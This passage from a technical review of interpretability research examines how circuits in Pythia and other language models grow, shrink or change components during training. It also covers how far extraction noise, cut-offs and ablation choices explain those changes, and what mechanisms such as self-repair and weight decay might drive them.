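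The early model does not yet suppress "John". In the finished Pythia-160M, head (8,9) attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit for "John". At step 2,000, this head put less than 1 per cent of its attention there. By step 3,000, it put 85 per cent there, and performance was recovering.

Dahiya and Blondin then moved the finished head's weights into the early model and left everything else as it was.

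| Model | Early logit difference | With the finished head | Share of the total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 35% |
| Pythia-410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 68% |
| Pythia-1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 41% |

One head was enough to shift the average preference from the wrong name to the right one. The rest of the improvement must come from other changes. When the researchers replaced the head's output with its average, the finished models still got 78 to 99 per cent of cases right.

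Information at the second "John" in the sentence also went from hurting Pythia-160M's performance to helping it during training. Disrupting the model's internal state at that word improved the logit difference by 0.95 at step 2,000 but reduced it by 4.12 at the end of training.

However, the model's behaviour also changed during this shift. At the low point, Pythia-160M's top prediction was neither name on almost 99 per cent of the prompts, so it was hardly doing the task yet. Still, a researcher who saw only the finished circuit would not have guessed that copying came first and hurt performance.

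### Where the algorithm may have changed unnoticed

In the other cases, a change of algorithm is harder to rule out because researchers seldom identified the components' roles at both the start and end of the period. The table groups the changes by kind and summarizes the evidence for each.

| Kind | Case | Causal test | Was the algorithm the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | Agreement neurons in Pythia | Yes, at every checkpoint | Unknown; roles identified only in the finished Pythia-1B |
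| Growing | Weak induction heads in Pythia-1B | No | Unknown |
| Growing | Fact-recall heads in OLMo-7B | No | Unknown |
| Replacement | Agreement heads in Pythia | Yes, at every checkpoint | In outline; the new route has an extra step |
| Replacement | Induction heads in Pythia-1B | Yes, early and late | The copying role persists; other steps unchecked |
| Replacement | Neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B | Yes, for 16 of 169 elements | Unknown |
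| Change of role | Induction head (6,1) in OLMoE | Yes, in the finished model | Possibly not |
| Change of role | Second mention of the name in IOI | Yes, early and late | No |

Whether Pythia-1B handles subject-verb agreement the same way throughout training depends on how detailed the description is. In broad terms it does: it registers the subject's number, carries it to the end of the sentence and picks a verb form. But the old head, (15,7), is in the last layer and acts directly on the output, while the new one, (13,7), has two layers above it. In those layers, Yao and colleagues found eight neurons that respond to the subject's number. Three push the output towards the correct verb form and five push it away. Removing the five increases the agreement gap by a quarter. The finished model therefore has a step after the head that the old head's position didn't allow.

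At step 2,000, (15,7) took the subject's number almost entirely from the subject. In the finished model, (13,7) reads it from both the subject and the preposition, and the connection from the preposition has about half as much effect as the one from the subject. Some earlier component must therefore copy the number to the preposition.

The evidence is thinner for the few hundred neurons at step 2,000. Yao and colleagues compare the shrinking circuit to grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and later replaces the memorised answers with a general rule. If that happened here, the early neurons might have handled many nouns separately, while the final ones detect plurals in general. The final circuit works on new nouns and on sentences from Wikipedia, but nobody has run the same tests on the early one. If the early neurons work only for particular nouns, the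 model changed its algorithm while its accuracy stayed nearly the same.

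## How much of the change in size comes from the measuring method

Most studies of training search for circuits at different checkpoints and compare the results. But a search can return different circuits even when the model has not changed, and across checkpoints those differences would look like growth, shrinkage or turnover. Several groups have measured this effect by keeping the model fixed and varying only the cut-off, the prompts, the scoring method or the ablation.

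### What an 80 per cent cut-off does

Suppose three heads share one role, such as copying a name to the end of the sentence, and contribute 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the effect. The smallest circuit that keeps 80 per cent of the effect contains the top two. If six heads share the same role and contribute 30, 25, 15, 12, 10 and 8 per cent, the top three reach only 70 per cent, so the smallest circuit contains four. The circuit is twice as large, although the algorithm and the output are the same.

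In that example, the work really has spread over more heads. But the count can also change when the heads' contributions barely change. If the three heads' contributions shift to 50, 29 and 21 per cent, the top two fall just short of 80 per cent, and the circuit grows from two heads to three.

Heads near the cut-off can swap just as easily. If the fourth head's contribution in the group of six falls from 12 to 10.9 and the fifth's rises from 10 to 11.1, the fifth head replaces the fourth in the circuit. The circuit still has four heads, but its Jaccard similarity to the earlier version is 0.6 (three shared heads out of five), even though every head has kept its role and no contribution has changed by more than 1.1 points.

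### How noisy the scores are

Researchers estimate each edge's contribution from a sample of prompts, so the ranking of edges near the cut-off is uncertain. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much each edge's score varies between prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation was often about half the mean with exact patching, and often exceeded the mean with EAP's gradient estimates.

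Averaging over n prompts reduces the error. If CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, then

relative standard error of the average = CV / √n

Tigges and colleagues used 70 prompts for IOI. With a CV of 1, the relative error is 12 per cent, so the heads at 12 and 10 in the example would have standard errors of about 1.4 and 1.2. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the two heads would change places in about one search in seven. With a CV of 0.5, as in exact patching, they would change places in about one in sixty. These figures are only illustrative, since Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG, which may be more or less noisy than EAP.

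To see the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues repeated the search 100 times, each time resampling the same set of prompts with replacement (a bootstrap). Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average edge similarity of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. With newly generated prompts of the same kind, the average was 0.79. In theory, two new samples should differ about as much as two resamples of the same size, so the bootstrap may overstate the noise a researcher would meet in practice.

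Circuits in Llama-3.2-1B were less stable than those in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues found the opposite trend during training, when circuit membership changed less in larger models. However, they compared nodes, which can stay the same while the edges between them change.

Search settings can affect the measured circuit size even when the prompts stay the same. The table shows seven searches for the greater-than circuit in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The number of shared edges is calculated from the reported sizes and Jaccard scores.

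| Scoring method | Scores combined by | Replacement activation | Edges | Shared with the 28-edge circuit | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, along inputs | Sum | Mean | 28 | 28 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG, along inputs | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 16 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, along inputs | Median | Corrupted prompt | 10 | 3 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, along inputs | Sum | Mean at each position | 33 | 14 | 0.41 |
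| EAP-IG, along activations | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 17 | 4 | 0.20 |
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 23 | 15 | 0.20 |
| Gradient at the two end points | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 13 | 0.20 |

Six of the seven circuits range from 10 to 28 edges, although their errors are almost the same. Changing the replacement activation from the corrupted prompt's value to a mean added 12 edges and removed none. Taking the median score instead of the sum gave a 10-edge circuit that shares only three edges with the largest of the six. A researcher who found circuits of 10 and 28 edges at two checkpoints would probably report substantial growth.

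The same settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges for IOI, but those circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so they are weak evidence about the size of circuits that work.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind by varying how common the words were in their copying task. The rule is the same for rare and common words, so any difference between the circuits should come from the inputs or the search.

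They sorted words by frequency in Pythia's training data and took four bands, each with 703 lowercase words matched for length. A fifth condition, the control, mixed the bands in natural proportions. They generated three separate sets of sequences for each condition and ran ACDC on each set in five models, which gave 75 circuits.

| Model | Edge similarity, same band | Edge similarity, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
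|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

In the larger models, two circuits from the same band share few edges, hardly more than circuits from different bands do. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges found for a band appeared in all three extractions. But a circuit from one set of sequences worked about as well on another set from the same band, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.

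Word frequency also affected circuit size, with rarer words giving larger circuits in the four larger models. Pythia-410M's circuit contained 4.9 per cent of the model's edges for the rarest band of words and 4.1 per cent for the most common, a difference of about 650 edges. In Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 3.2 and 2.5 per cent, so the rare-word circuit was more than a quarter larger. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the experiment with subject-verb agreement, rarer nouns did not consistently give larger circuits, so there is no general correction for word frequency.

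A circuit found on one band does not always work well on another. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92 per cent accurate on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands were only 72 per cent accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. Pruning on easy inputs can therefore remove edges that harder inputs need.

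The edges that most of the circuits share are enough to do the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a core containing only the edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions, and a larger core containing those selected in at least three. The smaller core kept 67 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia-160M and 14 per cent in Pythia-1.4B. In every model above 70 million parameters, the larger core closed at least 99 per cent of the performance gap between the smaller core and the full circuits.

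ACDC's pruning method explains how this can happen. Suppose two edges carry the same information to the same place. Removing either one alone does little harm, so ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other, which is now the only route. If a different sample of prompts makes the first edge look slightly more important, ACDC may keep that one instead. Edges found in only one band fit this account. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked all edges by EAP-IG score, most of the one-band edges ranked too low to be included in a circuit of the same size, and about nine in ten appeared in only one of three extractions.

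Heads known to take part in copying were much steadier. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend to the word to be copied had edges in the strict core. Many of the edges that appeared only some of the time belonged to heads that have diffuse attention or attend mainly to the first token.

### Thresholds and methods can change the trend with scale

ACDC's pruning threshold has an even larger effect on circuit size than the choice of words. Circuit size differed by a factor of two to three between the thresholds just above and just below the chosen one. For comparison, the largest circuit among the four larger Pythia models has 3.7 times as many edges as the smallest.

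The same change of threshold made little difference to how well the circuits transferred. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured transfer by comparing how much accuracy a band's edges outside the strict core added on other bands with how much they added on their own. This ratio was between 81 and 97 per cent and changed by at most 5.5 percentage points between thresholds. They describe these edges as found in one band only, but the accuracy gained equals the whole difference between the strict core and the full circuit, so the edges probably include some that several bands share.

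The choice of search method can also change the apparent growth with model size. The EAP-IG circuit that reached half of the model's accuracy had 1.5 times as many edges as the ACDC circuit in Pythia-70M, and 5 times as many in Pythia-1.4B. From Pythia-160M to Pythia-1.4B, the copying circuit grows by a factor of 1.5 with ACDC and about 4 with EAP-IG. The two methods had different accuracy targets, and the EAP-IG sizes are approximate. Still, part of the growth Tigges and colleagues found may come from EAP-IG ranking edges less well in larger models.

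### Which connections the test leaves running

A circuit's size also depends on how strictly researchers test it. In an edge-level test, only the selected edges carry activations from the clean prompt. In a source-level test, selecting one edge lets every edge leaving the same component carry them, so the tested circuit includes many edges that the search excluded.

Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the strict core. In Pythia-1.4B, the core's accuracy was 12 per cent at edge level and about 97 per cent at source level, a gap of 85 points, compared with 22 points in Pythia-70M. If researchers used a source-level test to find the smallest circuit, they would stop at far fewer edges. The undercount would probably be worst in the largest model, which could hide real growth with scale.

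The choice of ablation can also change the measured size of a circuit, because faithfulness scores depend on what replaces the removed activations, as Miller and colleagues warned in 2024. The 75 copying circuits were tested with three kinds of replacement, keeping the same edges each time. With values from corrupted prompts, the circuits of the four larger models were 88 to 96 per cent accurate on their own band. With average values, accuracy ranged from 14 to 68 per cent across all five models. With zeros, circuits in models of 410 million parameters and above were almost never right. A circuit that easily passes an 80 per cent threshold with one ablation may therefore need many more edges to pass with another.

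### When different circuits do mean different mechanisms

To check whether these tests can distinguish circuits that differ, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two known mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether a small transformer should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. They trained ten models, and seven learned both rules. In six of those seven, removing attention heads damaged only copying and removing MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers, which confirmed that the two rules used different components.

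In those six models, circuits for the same rule had an edge similarity of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.21, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect a large difference in mechanism. It is less certain to detect a difference between two mechanisms that share many components in a large pretrained model.

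Such differences also occur within ordinary tasks. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several versions of four common tasks, for example with active or passive sentences, or with two or three names. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each version and tested it on the others. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither.

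Some of the failures were large. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Rai and colleagues counted a failure only if it exceeded the noise from resampling the test prompts. This threshold does not account for differences between repeated extractions, so some of the smaller failures may still be noise.

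Edge similarity was a poor predictor of which circuits would transfer. Its median was 0.54 for circuit pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way. Researchers need to run each circuit on the other condition's prompts to tell whether the mechanism changed or only the edges did.

Rai and colleagues also found that one circuit can combine two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition failed on the box task, and a circuit for the box task did poorly on addition. A single circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. A circuit can therefore meet an 80 per cent threshold for average faithfulness even when different prompts use different parts of it.

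### Heads, neurons and two scoring methods

Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal designed to preserve the total attribution from one layer to the next. They studied six tasks in five models, using 1,000 prompts per task. For each prompt, they kept the 10 per cent of units with the highest scores. They defined a task's circuit as the units kept for at least half of its prompts.

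Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56.

Part of the reason is that EAP-IG gives high scores to MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit made of the top 10 per cent of its 234 components has 24 components. If all 24 are MLP blocks, the circuits for any two prompts share at least 22, so their Jaccard similarity is at least 0.85, whatever the tasks. In practice, MLP blocks made up 93.5 per cent of this model's EAP-IG circuits.

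Whether a circuit seemed stable depended on the unit. In the table, reuse is the median share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more accuracy a task loses when researchers remove its own circuit than when they remove another task's.

| Unit | Method | Reuse across prompts | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
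| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Heads and MLP blocks recur from prompt to prompt, but most of them matter for other tasks too. A circuit made of them may therefore look stable during training because it consists largely of parts that every task needs. Neurons are much more specific to a task, but few recur from prompt to prompt, so a neuron circuit may look unstable because the neurons in it depend on which prompts were used.

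Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B through ten checkpoints of a training run of about 4 trillion tokens. Here they counted only the heads and MLP blocks that appeared for at least 95 per cent of prompts. These made up 44 to 67 per cent of each prompt's circuit in the first 32 billion tokens, depending on the task, but between 0 and 26 per cent for most of the main training stage.

Li and Subramani defined each prompt's circuit as the highest-scoring 10 per cent of the model's 272 components, so it always has about 27. The circuit shared across prompts shrank from roughly 12–18 components to at most 7 because the highest-scoring components came to differ more between prompts. The shrinkage does not mean that the model needed fewer components.

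The early agreement between prompts may have little to do with the tasks, since accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice questions stayed near chance for most of the main stage. In the final stage, reuse on one multiple-choice task rose to 30–33 per cent as accuracy jumped from 38 to 98 per cent, while reuse on IOI fell to 7 per cent. Li and Subramani do not report repeating any extractions, so it is unclear how much of these changes is noise.

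### Many correct circuits in a tiny network

More prompts and exact scores would reduce the noise, but they might not lead to a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network computed exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, using two hidden layers of three neurons each. In that network, they found 85 different circuits that always gave the right output with the rest of the network removed.

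Some of the 85 circuits probably only add idle connections to a smaller circuit, so there may be fewer separate solutions. But each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of valid explanations, each a circuit paired with an interpretation, rose from 38 to 910,000. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit did not settle which explanation was right.

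These networks are far simpler than language models and had only one function to learn. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer valid explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The result shows that two searches can return different circuits without either being wrong, even when there is no noise, but it doesn't show how many equally good circuits a language model has.

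### Repeating the extraction at one checkpoint

These findings suggest a test for any claim that a circuit changed during training. Researchers should extract the circuit several times at the same checkpoint, with new prompts each time, and count only what exceeds that spread as a change. For size, this means comparing the difference between two checkpoints' average counts with the variation among repeats. For membership, let W be the average Jaccard similarity between repeats at the same checkpoint and B the average between circuits from different checkpoints. The evidence for turnover is then

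D = W − B

In Pythia-1.4B, for example, repeated extractions of the copying circuit had a W of 0.39. Taken alone, a similarity of 0.37 between two checkpoints would look like heavy turnover, but D would be only 0.02.

To check whether D could be due to chance, researchers can shuffle the circuits between the two checkpoints and count how often D is at least as large as the observed value. Three extractions per checkpoint are too few, because six circuits split into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. With five extractions there are 126 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is 0.008. Bayat Makou and colleagues also recommend at least five extractions for models with a billion or more parameters.

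Computing time is the main obstacle. Extracting the 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or nearly ten GPU-hours each. At that rate, five extractions at each of the 154 Pythia checkpoints would take about 7,500 GPU-hours for one model and one task. Researchers could use fewer checkpoints or a faster method such as EAP-IG.

Repeating a measurement reveals random error but not bias. If a method ranks edges less accurately at some checkpoints than at others, all the repeats will share the error, so it helps to use a second method too. Researchers can also run the earlier checkpoint's circuit in the later model. If it works as well as the circuit extracted from the later model, the edges that changed were probably not essential.

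Among the studies of training, Wilam's comes closest to this standard. Wilam compared two batches of prompts at each checkpoint and found more change late in training than the differences between batches could explain.

Other studies tested different sources of error. Yao and colleagues used two scoring methods. The number of agreement neurons they found in Pythia-1B fell 18-fold, far more than the two- to threefold difference that ACDC's threshold makes. Xu checked turnover among induction heads at several cut-offs.

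Tigges and colleagues report one circuit for each model, task and checkpoint, so some of the fluctuation they saw between neighbouring checkpoints may be extraction noise. Noise alone is less likely to explain the gradual rise in similarity to the final circuit, because a constant amount of noise would lower the similarity equally throughout training. Noise could contribute to the rise if circuits become easier to measure as the model improves.

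However, the best evidence for turnover doesn't depend on extracting a circuit. Researchers can choose a head in advance and intervene on it at every checkpoint, without searching for a circuit or setting a cut-off. Yao and colleagues did this in Pythia-1B and saw one agreement head take over from another. Extraction noise can't explain a shift that large, so at least some turnover is real.

But following a few heads doesn't show whether the whole circuit grew or shrank. To measure the whole circuit, researchers have to choose a cut-off for which of the many weaker components to count, so the measured size again depends on the cut-off.

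## Why training can move a fixed algorithm between components

Training adjusts weights to lower the loss. If a function moves from one head to another and the output stays the same, the loss hardly changes, so it isn't obvious why training would cause the move. Researchers have proposed several causes, some of which predict that circuits shrink, while others predict that they grow or change in no consistent direction. Most of the direct tests used networks far smaller than Pythia.

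### Backups for a missing head

When Wang and colleagues removed the name-movers from GPT-2 small, backup heads took over the copying. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that each called for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer's attention heads with the output from a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer changed its contribution to the logit of the model's top answer.

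In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that raised the answer's logit more than before. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit but now lowered it less. When the researchers ablated layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from MLP blocks, so other heads took over very little.

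Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for individual heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount it adds to the right token's logit without passing through later components. When someone ablates the head,

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the model's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If the direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

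Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was partial on average but varied widely from token to token, sometimes more than replacing the removed head's effect. Some of it came from the way a model rescales the residual stream before computing the logits, rather than from any component. The model divides the stream by a measure of its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the other components' outputs have more effect on the logits. This rescaling made up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect.

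Another part of the compensation came from small groups of neurons in the MLP blocks, and these neurons differed between prompts. After the ablation of one head in Pythia-160M, no fixed group of neurons compensated for it, and no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

Self-repair could make it easier for a head to leave a circuit during training. If a head's direct effect is 1 logit and the rest of the model makes up 70 per cent of that when the head is removed, the output changes by only 0.3 logits. Removing the head then raises the training loss less than it would without self-repair, so there is less pressure to preserve the head, and some other pressure may be enough to make it fade.

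But repair after an ablation doesn't prove that heads replace one another in this way during training. An ablation removes a head all at once while every weight stays fixed, and it can put the model in a state that no real text would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of this, as the rescaling seems to be. In training, a head's contribution shrinks over many steps while all the other weights can adapt, so a different head could take over its function even in a model with no self-repair. Where repair restores only 70 per cent, the weights still have to change before performance fully recovers.

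Rushing and Nanda informally observed that models don't seem to repair the loss of induction heads or previous-token heads, yet Xu saw induction heads replaced during training. If both observations hold, turnover can happen without self-repair. Both studies of self-repair used fully trained models. A better test would ablate a head during training, shortly before another component takes over its function, and check whether that component is the one that compensates.

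Wang and colleagues suspected that models develop backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found the same effect in a model trained without it. They conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would favour models that still work without that component. Another possibility, discussed by Rushing and Nanda, is that many heads can do the same task, and the first to detect that it is needed does it and signals that it is done. As evidence, they note that the backup name-movers do move names on other kinds of text. Such spare heads would already be able to perform the role before they joined the circuit.

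*Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) reports that one kind of redundancy rose during training in a GPT-2 model, from 0.52 at step 10,000 to 0.72 at step 300,000. A score of 1 means that a linear formula can predict a layer's attention output perfectly from the layer's input. Because the score measures whether attention adds new information, two heads could do identical work and still score low.

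### Many settings with the same loss

Some of a network's weights can often change without changing its loss, which researchers call degeneracy. The directions in which the weights can move while the loss stays the same are called flat directions, and moving along them can affect circuit size.

Suppose heads A and B both copy the right name to the output. They add a and b to the logit difference, and the training text calls for a total of 1:

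L = ½(a + b − 1)²

The loss is zero everywhere on the line a + b = 1, but the smallest circuit that keeps 80 per cent of the performance depends on the position along the line.

| a | b | Smallest circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | A |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | A and B |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | B |

If a model moved down this table during training, its circuit would grow from one head to two, then shrink back to one. The first and last circuits would have a Jaccard similarity of 0, but the algorithm, "copy the name", and the output would stay exactly the same throughout.

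Noise in this one task can't move the model along the line, because the gradient is a + b − 1 for both heads. Every training example therefore changes a and b equally, and a − b stays the same. But real heads also help to predict other text, and they respond somewhat differently to each sentence, so their gradients differ and a − b can change. Training corrects changes in the sum but not in the difference, so small changes can add up. If each training step moved a by 0.001 in a random direction along the line, the typical distance after Pythia's 143,000 steps would be 0.001 × √143,000, or about 0.38. That is enough to take a from 0.9 to about 0.5 and add a second head to the circuit.

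Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, analyzed this process in a two-layer linear network that keeps training on new examples. Noise accumulates along the set of best solutions, like the diffusion of a particle, but stays bounded in directions that would raise the loss. The network's internal response to an input drifts more slowly if that input is common. If the same holds for language models, circuits for common constructions should have less turnover than circuits for rare ones.

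*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that in a deep linear network, a random walk among equivalent solutions quickly ruins a decoder fitted to the original hidden layer, even though the network's outputs never change. Such drift could also make a list of a circuit's components go out of date.

Language models do have flat directions. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) estimates degeneracy throughout the training of small transformers and reports preliminary evidence that it is linked to the stages of their development. This does not show that work moves between heads along a flat direction. Wilam's code model is consistent with that idea, since its neurons kept changing while the learning rate was constant, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

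### How weight decay chooses between sharing and concentration

Most developers train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It acts much like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and this penalty can differ between sets of weights with the same loss. Whether the penalty is lower for one head or two depends on how a head produces its output.

If each output is a single weight, the penalty is a² + b², which for a fixed sum is lowest when a and b are equal. If each output is instead the product of L weights, the penalty for producing a is lowest when every weight is a^(1/L), so their squares add up to L·a^(2/L). The table gives the total for both heads, divided by L.

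| Weights multiplied | One head does everything | Split 0.9 and 0.1 | Split 0.5 and 0.5 | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.50 | Equal sharing |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No preference |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.26 | One head |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.41 | One head |

Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, apply the same formula to whole matrices, replacing *a* with the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix transmits information in each of its separate directions. According to *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026), the effect of depth persists in nonlinear networks.

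An attention head is closest to the second row. It multiplies a value matrix by an output matrix to write its output, and a query matrix by a key matrix to determine where it attends. In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) proved that penalising the squared weights of two matrices multiplied in this way leads to the same local minima as penalising the sum of the singular values of their product. In an idealised version of training, the two penalties become equal exponentially fast.

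On that row alone, weight decay would not favour one name-mover head over two. But each head also needs query and key weights to find the name, however little it then copies. If those weights add k per head to the weight-decay penalty, the total is 1 + 2k for two heads and 1 + k for one, so weight decay favours concentrating the copying in one head. Circuits that pass information through several layers multiply more matrices, which may also favour concentration.

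Weight decay can remove weak contributions. In a two-layer linear network, Kobayashi and colleagues show that a contribution of strength s shrinks to s − λ, or to zero if s is below λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.3, strengths of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.7, 0.3 and 0. With a single matrix instead of a product of two, all three would shrink by the same proportion, to 0.77, 0.46 and 0.15.

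How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay lowered the rank of attention matrices in language models, so the matrices used fewer separate directions. But *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found nearly full rank at the usual weight decay setting of 0.1, and the rank of the query-key product fell by roughly half only at 1.0. Both studies also measured rank within individual heads, and neither counted how many heads share a role.

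Wang and Jacot study linear networks with at least three layers, in which weight decay creates separate local minima of different rank. They prove that random sampling of training examples can move the network from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one but never back, provided the learning rate and weight decay are small enough. They acknowledge that the wait for such a jump can be extremely long. In one experiment, all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the three-layer networks did. If language models behaved this way, circuits would only shrink. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B shrank and then partly grew back, which is hard to reconcile with a strict one-way rule unless the rise was a measurement error.

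### Cheaper circuits and grokking

Now suppose head A needs slightly larger weights than head B to produce the same output, so the penalty is p·a + q·b with p greater than q. For a fixed a + b, the penalty is lowest when B produces all the output, even if q is only 1 per cent smaller than p. Training then has a preferred end point, unlike the drift along a flat direction that occurs when the heads are equally efficient.

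Researchers have used this kind of argument to explain grokking, the late switch from memorised answers to a general rule. In the usual example, a small network learns to add two numbers and keep the remainder, as on a clock face, and the sparser circuit for the rule takes over long after training accuracy has levelled off. Nanda, Varma, Merrill and their respective colleagues published accounts of this in 2023. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every extra sum, whereas a circuit for the general rule handles all sums with the same weights. Once both circuits fit the training data, weight decay shifts the computation to the general one.

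The agreement circuit in Pythia also shrank after accuracy had levelled off. Yao and colleagues pruned the final circuit in Pythia-1B by hand to 18 neurons and one head. Swapping in these components' activations from the partner sentence moved the agreement gap 83 per cent of the way to the partner's. Doing the same with about 6,000 times as many neurons moved it 88 per cent of the way. They also found that the head carries the subject's number in one of its 256 output dimensions. This looks like the low rank that weight decay produces, but singular versus plural is a single distinction, so one dimension may have been enough from the start. Repeating the measurement at an early checkpoint would show whether the head already used only one dimension then.

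The comparison with grokking has limits. In grokking, performance on new examples rises sharply when a circuit that needs smaller weights takes over, while Pythia-1B's agreement accuracy fell slightly as its circuit shrank. Grokking also replaces one algorithm with another, and it is unclear whether that happened in Pythia. Yao and colleagues say they can't explain the shrinking, but they hypothesise that the first circuit forms by chance from useful features and then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one. They didn't vary weight decay or measure each circuit's weights, so nobody knows whether the later circuit needs smaller ones.

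A model might also drop redundant heads because they make its predictions worse. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a one-layer attention model simple enough to solve exactly. In it, redundant heads add permanent noise unless the model's attention normalisation suppresses them. In a related model of learning from examples in the prompt, however, redundant heads do no lasting harm. It is still unclear which of the two more closely resembles a language model.

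### Heads that take on other work

A head can also leave a circuit because training gives it another function. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed experiment on this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained a transformer with two layers of eight heads to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two labelled images and a third to label, which showed the same character as one of the first two.

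The network could solve this by finding the matching image in the sequence and copying its label. Because each character kept the same label throughout training, the network could also memorize the label and look for it in the sequence. It learned to match images first, and later switched to using memorized labels.

The heads in layer 2 did the copying under both strategies and hardly changed. The switch happened in layer 1, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one. To confirm this, Singh and colleagues put the finished network's layer 2 into earlier checkpoints. The swap barely affected behaviour at checkpoints after the initial phase of training. When they froze layer 1 partway through training, the network kept the mix of strategies it had at that point.

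The strategies also helped each other. On data that only image matching could solve, a new network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it layer 2 from a network that had already learned to use remembered labels.

Singh and colleagues reproduce this pattern in a small mathematical model. Two strategies share the parts b and c, and each has a part of its own, a or d. The loss includes a penalty

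α |a|² |d|²

which is high only if both a and d are large, because layer 1 can't serve both strategies fully. In their simulation, a has 20 numbers and d has 160, so a forms first. But the strategy that uses d can reach a lower loss, so as d slowly grows, the penalty drives a back to zero.

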